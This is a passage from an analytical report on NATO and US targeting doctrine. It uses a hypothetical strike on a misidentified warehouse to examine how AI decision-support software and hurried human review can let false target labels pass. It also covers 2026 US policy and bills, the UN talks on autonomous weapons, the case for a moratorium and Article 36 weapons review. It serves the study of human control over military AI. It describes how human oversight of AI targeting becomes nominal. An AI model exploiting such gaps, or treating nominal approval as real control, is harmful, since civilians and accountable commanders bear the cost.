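A separate NATO doctrine, AJP-2.7, covers joint ISR, and AJP-3.9 cites it without specifying an edition. The targeting and joint ISR processes connect through a board that allocates drones and other sensors to the commands that request them. A reviewer who asks for another look at the warehouse is therefore probably competing with others for the same aircraft.

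### The warehouse in six phases

NATO and the United States both divide the targeting cycle into six phases but name the phases slightly differently. The table follows NATO's version. The North Atlantic Council is the alliance's political decision-making body. The "force commander" is the commander of the joint task force, and component commanders run its air, land and naval parts.

| Phase | Who decides | What they must check | Can they delegate? | What it produces |
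|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | The council approves categories of target, and the force commander sets objectives | Whether each category serves the objectives | The plan can delegate the power to validate targets | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
| 2. Target development | The force commander, as chair of the Target Validation Board | Function, location, sources, law and rules of engagement | Yes, a staff branch can chair the board | Joint target list, restricted target list or no-strike list |
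| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff only recommend | Weapon effects and expected civilian harm | Member states do much of the specialist work | Target nomination list and draft prioritised list |
| 4. Commander's decision | The force commander | Priority, and whether the civilian harm would be excessive | Yes, within set limits on collateral damage | Joint prioritised target list |
| 5. Planning and execution | Component commanders and the units that attack | Whether the target is still a valid military objective | Authority to approve an attack can pass down, but legal responsibility stays at every level | Orders, such as an air tasking order |
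| 6. Assessment | Staff recommend, and the force commander decides whether to attack again | Damage, effect on the enemy and harm to civilians | Components assess their own attacks | Damage assessments, and advice to attack again or remove the target |

In the first phase, the council approves broad "target sets", such as "military supply and storage", and reviews individual targets only when they are especially sensitive. The sets don't distinguish between military and civilian facilities, so putting the warehouse in that category doesn't establish whether an attack would be lawful. NATO requires a separate legal assessment before any attack. The targeting annex specifies the criteria for identifying targets, who may approve attacks and what material staff must archive. A two-year limit on database entries would fit well in the annex, but NATO doesn't require one.

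The second phase offers the best chance of catching the error. Analysts first record the building's identification, location, function, significance and description. The function recorded for the warehouse is wrong. Intelligence staff at least one level of command above the force commander then carry out what NATO calls quality control. They assess whether the supporting intelligence is accurate and seek a wider consensus among intelligence staff on what the building is for. If the file passes, the warehouse becomes a candidate target and goes to the Target Validation Board, where operations, intelligence and legal staff support the chair. Validation covers the law, the rules of engagement, the commander's objectives and the "accuracy and credibility of sources used to develop a target".

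Someone doing this properly would open the file and see that the entry was six years old. But the board could also confirm, correctly, that the entry came from a reliable analyst, and then validate the warehouse in good faith. NATO wants its main target database under constant review "to ensure currency and accuracy", but sets no interval. After the Minab strike, a former American intelligence analyst described a three-to-five-year rule, which at least makes it possible to show that a staff has broken it.

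AJP-3.9 is also inconsistent about which body validates targets. Its definitions assign the job to the Target Validation Board. Elsewhere, the Joint Targeting Coordination Board validates targets and may set up the Target Validation Board within itself, while a working group of intelligence and targeting staff "will validate" targets before they move on. The operation plan has to name the validating authority. If it does so unclearly, each body can assume that another has checked the target.

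Allies disagree about how much doubt should stop the targeting process. Under NATO doctrine, if there is doubt, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is presumed not to be contributing to military action. The doctrine also defines positive identification, the step that confirms what a target is, as giving "reasonable certainty" about its function and location. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt or reasonable certainty, so a reviewer who sees "75 percent" on the screen can't look up whether the other 25 percent counts as doubt. In 2021 the United States recorded a reservation to the presumption, stating that customary law contained no such rule and that applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows.

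Legal advisers should take part from the beginning and can ask for particular pieces of intelligence, such as a recent image of the loading bay. They only advise, and the commander remains responsible for the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the American equivalent, the staff judge advocate, the same advisory role.

The no-strike list probably would not have helped. It contains places that the council designated as protected for legal or policy reasons, and staff draw its first entries from the same database that holds the target entries. A food warehouse is protected by law like any other civilian object, but it appears on the list only if somebody put it there, so its absence is no evidence that it is a lawful target.

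In NATO's sequence, somebody must propose a building as a candidate target before it is validated, and a command formally nominates it for attack afterwards. By the third phase, staff are working on a building already validated as an "arms depot". They compare weapons, and certified analysts estimate the harm to civilians. NATO lacks some of the tools for this work and relies on member states, which may not share technical data on their weapons with every ally.

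In the fourth phase, the force commander approves the prioritised list, which is a formal order to attack. Each attack also needs separate approval from someone with target engagement authority, and who that is depends largely on the expected harm. The council sets the permitted level of collateral damage for the operation. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's senior operational commander, delegates part of the engagement authority to the force commander, who may delegate some of it to the component commanders. If a target exceeds one commander's limit, the decision goes to the next commander up. Decisions on sensitive targets go to the Supreme Allied Commander and sometimes to the council.

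NATO calls it "imperative" that staff keep formal records of decision-making and any advice, especially in the second and fourth phases. Target folders, which should hold all the information on each target, are also kept as operational records.

The duty to check a target continues after approval. A component commander must make sure that every target passed down has been validated and approved, but NATO adds that this does not relieve lower commanders of their own legal responsibilities. Those who carry out the attack may rely on the facts available to them and on those "that they should reasonably have obtained". The age of the warehouse entry is arguably such a fact for anyone with access to the file, but less clearly so for a pilot who received only coordinates and a time.

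The last phase covers physical damage, loss of function and the effect on the wider enemy system, and NATO includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. An analyst assessing loss of function might notice that the enemy's ammunition supply had not changed. The phase has four formal outputs: how far the attack achieved its effects, how to deal with unwanted effects, whether to attack again, and which targets to remove from the list. It does not formally require a finding on whether the building was correctly identified in the target folder.

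### Planned and fleeting targets

Doctrine calls this full sequence deliberate targeting. Staff use it for targets they know exist, and either schedule the attack or prepare it and wait for the right moment. Dynamic targeting is for targets that come up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. For these, components may work through a shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. "Fix" means establishing what the target is and where it is. Final approval comes in the "target" step.

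The shorter cycle contains the same checks in principle. NATO expects staff to find the resources to finish developing, validating and prioritising an unexpected target. They must also satisfy the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage before approval. NATO gives no minimum time for these steps.

Commanders can recover some of the lost time by making decisions beforehand. For time-sensitive targets, which usually warrant immediate attack, the force commander approves a matrix that sets out who may approve each type of attack, the authorised level of collateral damage, the staff who must contribute to identification and the acceptable risk. In NATO's sample matrix, a component commander may approve an attack on a dangerous air defence missile. An attack on a loaded ballistic missile launcher needs the force commander's approval, and an attack on a political leader who poses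 a threat needs the Supreme Allied Commander's. Wood places this kind of advance control in the "policy loop".

A commander can decide in advance how much risk a missile launcher justifies, but not whether a vehicle that a drone finds later is a launcher or a lorry with a pipe on it. NATO asks the force commander to set minimum requirements for identification and notes that these may call for several sensors or sources. The warehouse file, with three clues from different sources, would seem to meet such a requirement even though two of the clues are worthless.

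NATO also accepts that attacks on time-sensitive targets may involve more risk, provided they remain lawful. It wants legal and political advisers to be available. It warns commanders to limit the number of time-sensitive categories, because otherwise the priorities "may become meaningless".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat timing as the primary factor in choosing between deliberate and dynamic targeting, so even a warehouse can become a dynamic target. NATO's dynamic targeting can include listed targets that nobody selected for the current plan, as well as targets still in development. An officer who sees two supposedly military trucks at the warehouse's loading bay could decide that the chance to strike will be gone by evening. The building would then get an hour of scrutiny instead of several days because of the trucks, the weakest evidence in the file. Doctrine leaves the choice of process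 to the commander, and software that flags the trucks as they arrive makes the faster one more tempting.

Some fighting is too immediate even for the dynamic targeting process. NATO calls this "combat engagement" and leaves it to the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. AJP-3.9 also does not limit self-defence.

### Caveats and vetoes in a coalition

NATO owns few weapons, so most attacks need a member state to supply the aircraft or artillery. Each state can still set its own targeting guidance and attach caveats, which are national limits on what its forces may do. It appoints a national approval authority who knows these limits and can veto the state's participation in an attack. Officers have long called this person the "red card holder". The 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine no longer uses that term but retains the veto.

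Suppose that staff expect a strike on the warehouse to kill three civilians in the flats across the road. NATO's limit for the operation is ten, but one member state lets its own representative approve strikes expected to kill no more than two civilians. (All three figures are invented.) The force commander may approve the strike, but the stricter state's representative has to refer it to their government before that state's aircraft can take part. The government might agree, refuse or answer too late.

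A refusal ends one country's participation but doesn't necessarily stop the strike, because the force commander can assign the target to someone else. The veto is therefore a weaker safeguard for the people in the flats than it sounds. But it brings in a second group of officials who don't answer to the force commander, and one of them might ask how old the intelligence is. NATO says that national representatives should have access to target lists and studies at their level, which would give them a basis for such questions.

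States can also declare certain targets sensitive and review them through their own procedures. NATO asks them to announce this well in advance so that the schedule allows for the review. For fleeting targets, the review has to fit into the time left, which is one reason NATO wants states to settle their guidance before a crisis begins.

The allies also disagree about some of the law. If the wholesaler had let the army keep shells in one aisle, the building would have been "dual-use". AJP-3.9 treats such a building as one that may or may not be a military objective. Germany objected that a dual-use object is a military objective by definition. The United States, in a separate reservation to the passage on the no-strike list, said that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that military use removes a "dual-use" object's protected status. Two allies with the same file could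 therefore classify the warehouse differently, and software that gives both the same label would hide the disagreement.

### What the doctrine says about AI

AJP-3.9 does not discuss AI or machine-generated nominations, though it states that NATO lacks some of the "target automation tools" needed for detailed target work. *Joint Publication 3-60* has an appendix called "Targeting Automation", and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes* to its targeting doctrine mentions an appendix with the same name. "Automation" also covers databases and list-management software, so these titles alone do not establish any rule on AI.

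Every candidate target needs validation, whether a person or a machine suggested it, and only a commander or someone with delegated authority can approve an attack. These general requirements have an advantage over detailed rules for a particular technology, since an army can't avoid the duty to verify a target by buying a new kind of software.

But the rules are written for targets proposed by people and organisations. NATO lists nations, component commands and "appropriate organizations" as the bodies that submit candidates. A component command could submit sixty buildings that its software picked overnight, and AJP-3.9 would not oblige it to tell the board that software had picked them. The board has to examine the credibility of the sources, but its members may not count the fusion software as a source if they see it only as a display for other sources. In that case, they may check the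 drone and the phone separately and never ask why the software connected the phone to the warehouse.

The definition of positive identification has a similar gap. It lists visual recognition, electronic systems and biometric data among other methods, but leaves unclear whether a label from a computer-vision model counts as recognition or only as a reason for a person to look. NATO is more exact about casualty estimates, requiring the targeting annex to give details such as the population density tables and software versions to use. There is no matching requirement for the software that detects, matches or ranks targets.

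The procedure also relies on a manageable number of candidate targets. NATO acknowledges that targeting needs "considerable lead-in times" for analysis and specialist advice. But NATO sets no limit on how many targets a board may validate in a session, perhaps because the work of preparing target folders used to limit the number. If software prepares the folders, a board can follow every formal step and have only two minutes to consider each building.

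NATO-linked guidance has started to address AI directly. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, describes AI as a decision-support tool, warns commanders not to over-trust its output, and insists that legal responsibility stays with people. It offers practical advice but doesn't amend the targeting cycle. NATO and several member states have separate policies on AI.

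### Numbers and proportionality

The two sides of the proportionality test, civilian harm and military advantage, have no common unit, so comparing them requires judgement. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that numerical tools can displace this judgement. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths that a military sets in advance. If the estimate for a strike is below that number, the strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. The law requires an assessment of each case, and Dorsey fears that commanders will start to treat any strike below the cutoff as proportionate.

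Dorsey regards AI as the next step in a trend that long predates it. A system can estimate civilian harm much faster than analysts can and present its estimates as the result of optimisation. She expects several effects on commanders, including anchoring, where the first number people see pulls their later judgement towards it. A commander who receives an estimate of three deaths in the third phase may settle on a figure near three in the fourth, even if new information points to far more. She also expects a loss of skill, as officers who repeatedly accept the system's figures may become worse at making the assessment themselves. Dorsey accepts that such tools can also help protect civilians, but she is concerned about what happens when the figure replaces the reasoning.

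*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) traces "quantification logics" back to the Vietnam War. It also says the law requires an attacker to take constant care and exhaust the available precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On this view, a low estimate of civilian harm from striking a warehouse can't excuse a failure to find out who works there.

The reply is that numbers were part of targeting before AI and that a person still has to weigh them. Without an estimate of civilian harm, a commander would have little to weigh. NATO describes its estimation method as a tool to "aid and not replace" the commander's judgement. Even when the expected harm is within the approved limit, the commander must decide whether it would be excessive. The limit determines who may approve a strike, and an attack below it can still be unlawful. A limit of ten civilian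 deaths does not make it proportionate to kill two civilians to destroy one empty truck. A limit can also protect civilians, because the most harmful strikes need approval from more senior people.

This reply describes the rules correctly. But Dorsey's claim is mostly about what commanders do under pressure, and a sentence in a doctrine can't show that they actually weigh the harm when the estimate is below the limit. Her own case rests largely on general findings about bias, so it doesn't establish how often commanders rely on the number instead of their judgement either. Both sides could accept a test in which commanders review proposed strikes that fall below the limit but offer almost no military advantage, and researchers count how many they reject.

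The staff expected three deaths in the flats and counted nobody inside the warehouse as a civilian. If the strike would also kill the dozen workers, the correct figure is fifteen. That exceeds the hypothetical limit of ten, so the force commander would have had to send the file to a higher authority. The false label therefore made the strike look less harmful and kept it from more senior people who might have questioned it.

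## What allied AI policies and international talks say about human control

NATO's targeting doctrine does not discuss AI, so most rules on what people must do when software suggests a target are in separate AI policies. Governments wrote several of those policies with autonomous weapons in mind, so a policy can be strict about a missile that picks its own target but not apply to software that ranks suggested targets.

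### National and NATO policies

The table compares American, British and NATO policies with those of Canada and Australia. Directive 3000.09 sets Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. A Joint Service Publication, or JSP, gives instructions to all of British defence.

| Policy | Wording on people | Does it bind? | Does it reach decision support? | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Yes, within the Pentagon | No, only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests and legal review, plus approval by senior officials for many autonomous weapons |
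| UK, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Government policy, not law | The phrase covers weapons, but the ethical principles beside it cover all defence AI | Left to later instructions |
| UK, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) | Puts the 2022 principles into practice, including clearly defined means of human control | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | Yes | Documented risk assessment and assurance throughout a system's life |
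| NATO, Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | Political commitment | Yes, all AI applications | Verification and validation by NATO or member states, in general terms |
| Canada, defence policy (2017) | "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal capabilities | Policy commitment | Not expressly | None specified |
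| Australia, "System of Control" paper to the UN (2019) | Layers of control through law, design, training and command | Describes existing controls | Written about autonomous weapons, though the ordinary targeting controls apply to any attack | Legal weapons review and normal military procedure |

The American phrase is the oldest of these and still has no clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The phrase is vague because a ship under missile attack has seconds for judgement, while a staff planning to bomb a building may have weeks. But an officer can't tell from the directive how much judgement a given strike needs.

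For decision support, the directive's scope matters more than its wording. Suppose an American aircraft drops a guided bomb on the warehouse. A person selected the target, so the directive is concerned with whether the bomb reliably goes where that person sent it. The bomb does, so it complies. The directive doesn't cover the fusion software that supplied the false label, because the software isn't a weapon. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for all its AI, with wording close to NATO's, but these are general commitments without the directive's senior review process.

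Britain's rules go further: a British team that wanted to field the fusion software would have to assess its risks under JSP 936 and update the assessment as the software changed. The rules do not require assessors to ask what happens when a database entry is six years old, but if they did ask, the team might well fix the problem before anyone used the software in a war. The assessment would also cover only the system and the people who built it, so it would not show whether the reviewer on duty had more than two minutes.

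NATO's principles apply to any military use of AI. One of them is traceability, which means people should be able to understand an application and review its sources and procedures. If an approver couldn't find out that one clue was a phone at the fuel station next door, they could reasonably object that the software didn't meet this principle. But the principles are political commitments, so member states largely judge their own compliance.

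None of the six texts sets a minimum time for review, a maximum age for intelligence or a limit on how many targets one person may check. The term "context-appropriate" at least makes clear that such limits depend on the circumstances. Someone still has to set them, and the obvious place is the targeting annex for an operation, which is usually secret.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

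The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The public can read the 2018 edition, but an update in September 2024 had already replaced it, according to a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The April text has a new chapter on the future of targeting. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a human initiates actions, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

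This is a forecast in a doctrinal publication and does not authorise anyone to use such a system, but it describes a change of default that would matter a great deal to a reviewer short of time. If a human must initiate the strike on the warehouse, nothing happens until the reviewer gets to it, whereas if the AI initiates and the reviewer only monitors, the strike goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

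The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical. Approving a strike presumably counts, but it is less clear whether accepting a match between a phone and a building does. The error in the warehouse case was accepting such a match.

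On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that included an instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). It also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*). The White House said the update is meant to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The table above uses the directive's 2023 wording, which an update could change.

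Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, note in an article on the memorandum that it places accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. That fits the way armies already work. It also means that the people who judge whether control was adequate belong to the organisation that exercised it.

### Anthropic's refusal

Suppliers can set limits too. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 the American company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but did not rule out that later ones might be. A legal battle followed. The June memorandum then required agencies to end contracts with AI companies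 that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Observers largely saw this rule as a response to the dispute.

The refusal did not cover decision support. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and again on 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran. Neither use required Anthropic to give up its position on autonomous weapons. In the warehouse case, a language model could read the old database entry, write the summary that calls the building a "probable arms depot" and recommend placing it ninth on the list. As long as an officer then pressed the button, the model would not be part of a fully autonomous weapon.

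Critics can fairly object that Anthropic's limit addresses the rarer danger. Its reason, that the models are not reliable enough, applies almost as much to a model that summarises intelligence for a hurried reviewer as to one that steers a missile. In the first case the reviewer is supposed to catch the errors, so the limit depends on human review working, which Anthropic has little means of checking from outside a classified network.

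A supplier can write "no fully autonomous weapons" into a contract, and both parties will understand roughly what it rules out. But a clause requiring "adequate human review of every recommendation" would need someone to count reviewers and time their work, and few armed forces would let a contractor do that. Elected legislators also have a better claim than private companies to decide how a democracy fights, and several members of Congress took up the subject within months.

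### The American defence bill

Most of the bills came from Democrats. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office summarizes her bill in the one-page *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), which lists three prohibited uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Gizmodo described a bill by Adam Schiff that would give a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon and require detailed records of how the military selected targets. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

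The proposals that got furthest are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft. The Arms Control Association traces most of the language to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial portions to another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the draft to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion price and the administration's lack of transparency.

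The committee's text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force without such judgment. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the same bill directs the department to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed".

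Kelly's stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines the new phrase "ultimate human responsibility" as the "ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". The commander or operator must be able to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This is close to the NATO research group's working description of control, which also depends on people being informed.

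The bill applies to any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, so fusion software appears to be included. Three of the six design requirements fit software that produces target lists less well, because they concern supervising a weapon during a mission, stopping it, or taking manual control when an enemy jams it. Two others suit decision support. One requires that operators get enough information about a system's "decision logic" to understand and oversee it. The other requires the system to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and human operator actions that allow a review after the attack.

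Such records would help an investigator in the warehouse case by showing the three clues, perhaps their dates, and what the reviewer opened and for how long. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee's version mentions records of target selection data and logic but not of operator actions, though the version itself may include them. If negotiators dropped the requirement to record operator actions from the law, an army could comply with records that show exactly what the software recommended but not whether anyone examined the recommendation.

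Kelly's stand-alone bill also has wide exceptions. Its design requirements all apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duty to let people supervise or intervene applies "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that designs a system to run too fast for anyone to intervene could argue that intervention is not appropriate to its design. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The stand-alone bill's wording is too loose to guarantee that.

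The stricter checks would apply only to weapons, not to fusion software. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the military fields it, and an independent team would have to try to deceive it with jamming and false signals. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds.

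*Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) also lists a section titled "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". If this section makes AI outputs traceable to their sources, as its title suggests, it could help more in the warehouse case than all the language on ultimate responsibility. Another section orders an assessment of how AI affects the skills of military personnel, which is one of Dorsey's concerns about commanders who rely on calculated estimates of civilian harm.

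Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version, by contrast, would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. It names operational planning, target development, weaponeering (the choice of weapon) and engagement recommendations, which closely match what the fusion software does. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change". He said that the Pentagon had used many such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He added that planning by many human experts has checks and balances built in, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its plan.

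The House committee's provision covers the right systems but leaves the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the House draft, unlike the Senate's, did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. A compromise could apply the Senate's requirements on information and records to every system on the House's list, or it could keep only the parts that no one opposes.

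Both bills would collect reports of AI problems. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the House bill would set up an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme to identify, track, analyse and fix problems from the development, testing, purchase and operation of AI across the department. The Senate committee wants a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version, modelled on aviation safety reporting, includes cases where an AI capability selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. It also lets operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

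Near misses are valuable because there ought to be many more of them than wrongful strikes. If a reviewer noticed how old the warehouse entry was and removed the building from the target list, a report could lead to a search for other old entries. But a repository can only hold errors that someone noticed. A staff that never checks its targets will report very few, and an official comparing units might mistake that for a good record. The software in the warehouse case also worked as designed, but with bad data, so a unit might not regard the error as an AI incident.

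Congress had not enacted any of this by November 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July, 219 to 206. In the Senate, a vote to open debate had failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, after Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. Senate leaders withdrew the motion on 23 July, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026), and Congress left at the end of September to campaign for the midterm elections. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes work in November on a negotiated final version. Even a signed law might not settle the matter, because the administration has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power under recent defence statutes, or refused to follow them, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

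Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The pending bills only partly address this problem of nominal control. They would give reviewers better information and investigators better records, but their published wording would not require anyone to give reviewers more time. Just Security notes that public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, although they are only one of the military uses of AI that can affect civilians.

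### The United Nations talks

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. After more than a decade of discussion, its group of governmental experts agreed in September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

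States took up that result at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. The Turkish news channel Anews reported that they gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form. It could be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

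In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference itself, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Anews reported that the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts are due to make their recommendation in 2028. If consensus fails again, supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but the major military powers could stay away.

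American allies have disagreed for years about human control over weapons. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach, under which states would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. In 2023 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined the United States in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. Both proposals would rule out weapons that can't comply with the law. They differ mainly over how much new law is needed, and over whether human control is a requirement in itself or one way of meeting existing requirements.

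States have limited these talks to autonomous weapons, so the talks do not cover decision support. In the warehouse case, people intervened at nomination, validation and approval, so the instrument would not cover the strike, however little those people knew. The International Committee of the Red Cross's proposals would not cover it either, because they also address only autonomous weapons. They would prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest.

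States could bring some decision-support systems under the treaty by adopting Blanchard and Bruun's view that passive approval makes a system autonomous in practice. If the treaty counted only informed intervention as intervention, an army could not avoid its rules by adding a person who has two minutes to press a button. States that already use decision support on a large scale would have reason to resist this definition. It would also be hard to apply, because whether the treaty covered a system would depend on how a particular staff used it at a given time. A definition based on what the machine can do is easier to verify, but it gives armies an incentive to keep a nominal human in the process.

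### Summits and declarations on military AI

Decision support gets more attention in voluntary agreements. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that covers military AI as a whole and asks for appropriate human involvement in its use, including human judgement and control over the use of force. China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. The United States and China did not sign.

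The United States had earlier sponsored the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It expressly includes decision support systems. Endorsing states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They should also ensure that relevant defence staff can audit a system's data sources and documentation. Both measures address failures in the warehouse case, where the reviewer took the label on trust and nobody could readily see what it was based on.

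The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors or complaints procedure. It still helps officers, journalists and members of parliament question a government about how it trains its reviewers against automation bias, because a government that endorsed the declaration can't easily say they have no right to ask. The Netherlands and South Korea also led a 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI in general, which at least gives states a UN forum for discussing systems that aren't weapons.

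The agreements that cover decision support are not binding, and the talks that might produce binding law are about autonomous weapons, partly because campaigners and diplomats started with those. Decision support is also harder to regulate in practice. States know how to ban or restrict a kind of weapon, but decision support is a way of organising a headquarters, and few governments would let others inspect one.

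### The case for and against a moratorium

A moratorium on AI in targeting would go further than any of these agreements. Armed forces would stop using AI to propose or rank targets until they could show that people control the results. The main argument for a moratorium is that armies are using these systems now, while the experts in Geneva will not even recommend a legal form for their instrument until 2028, and that instrument does not cover decision support anyway. If errors lead to deaths, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software.

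The first difficulty with a moratorium would be defining what must stop. Even a map that plots radar contacts or a spreadsheet that sorts buildings by date helps to suggest targets. If the moratorium covered only machine learning, an army could go back to rules that experts wrote by hand and get much the same list of targets. Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance because satellites can't photograph software as they can silos or launchers, so a government that complied might suspect its enemy of cheating.

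A ban could also remove tools that protect civilians. The same software that labels a depot can flag a nearby school or show that workers are unloading flour. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer of the service, supports legislative oversight of AI in target planning but warns that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities. He expects that restrictions will be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves. An army without the software would still have its old databases, so a planner with a paper list could also have nominated the warehouse.

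That last objection is weaker than it looks, because a planner working from a paper list would probably not have produced sixty targets for one afternoon, and the reviewer would have had more time to check the entry. A moratorium would protect the building largely by slowing the staff down, and a commander could get the same protection by shortening the list, without a treaty or an agreed definition of AI.

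## Testing and legal review before a system is used

A moratorium that lasts until armed forces can show that people control the results would need an accepted way to show this. Before armed forces use new equipment, lawyers already review whether its use would be lawful, and engineers and soldiers test whether it works. Both practices were developed for weapons, and neither fits fusion software very well.

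### Does decision support need a legal weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare", so it is unclear whether software that only recommends targets needs a review.

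Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, proposes four criteria, which she derives from how states have understood the terms. An item needs review if it meets all four: it must pose a challenge to applying humanitarian law, be integral to military decision-making, have a significant impact on operations and contribute to critical offensive capabilities. The fusion software in the warehouse case would meet them, since it supplied the identification that the strike's legality depended on. A program that schedules truck repairs probably would not.

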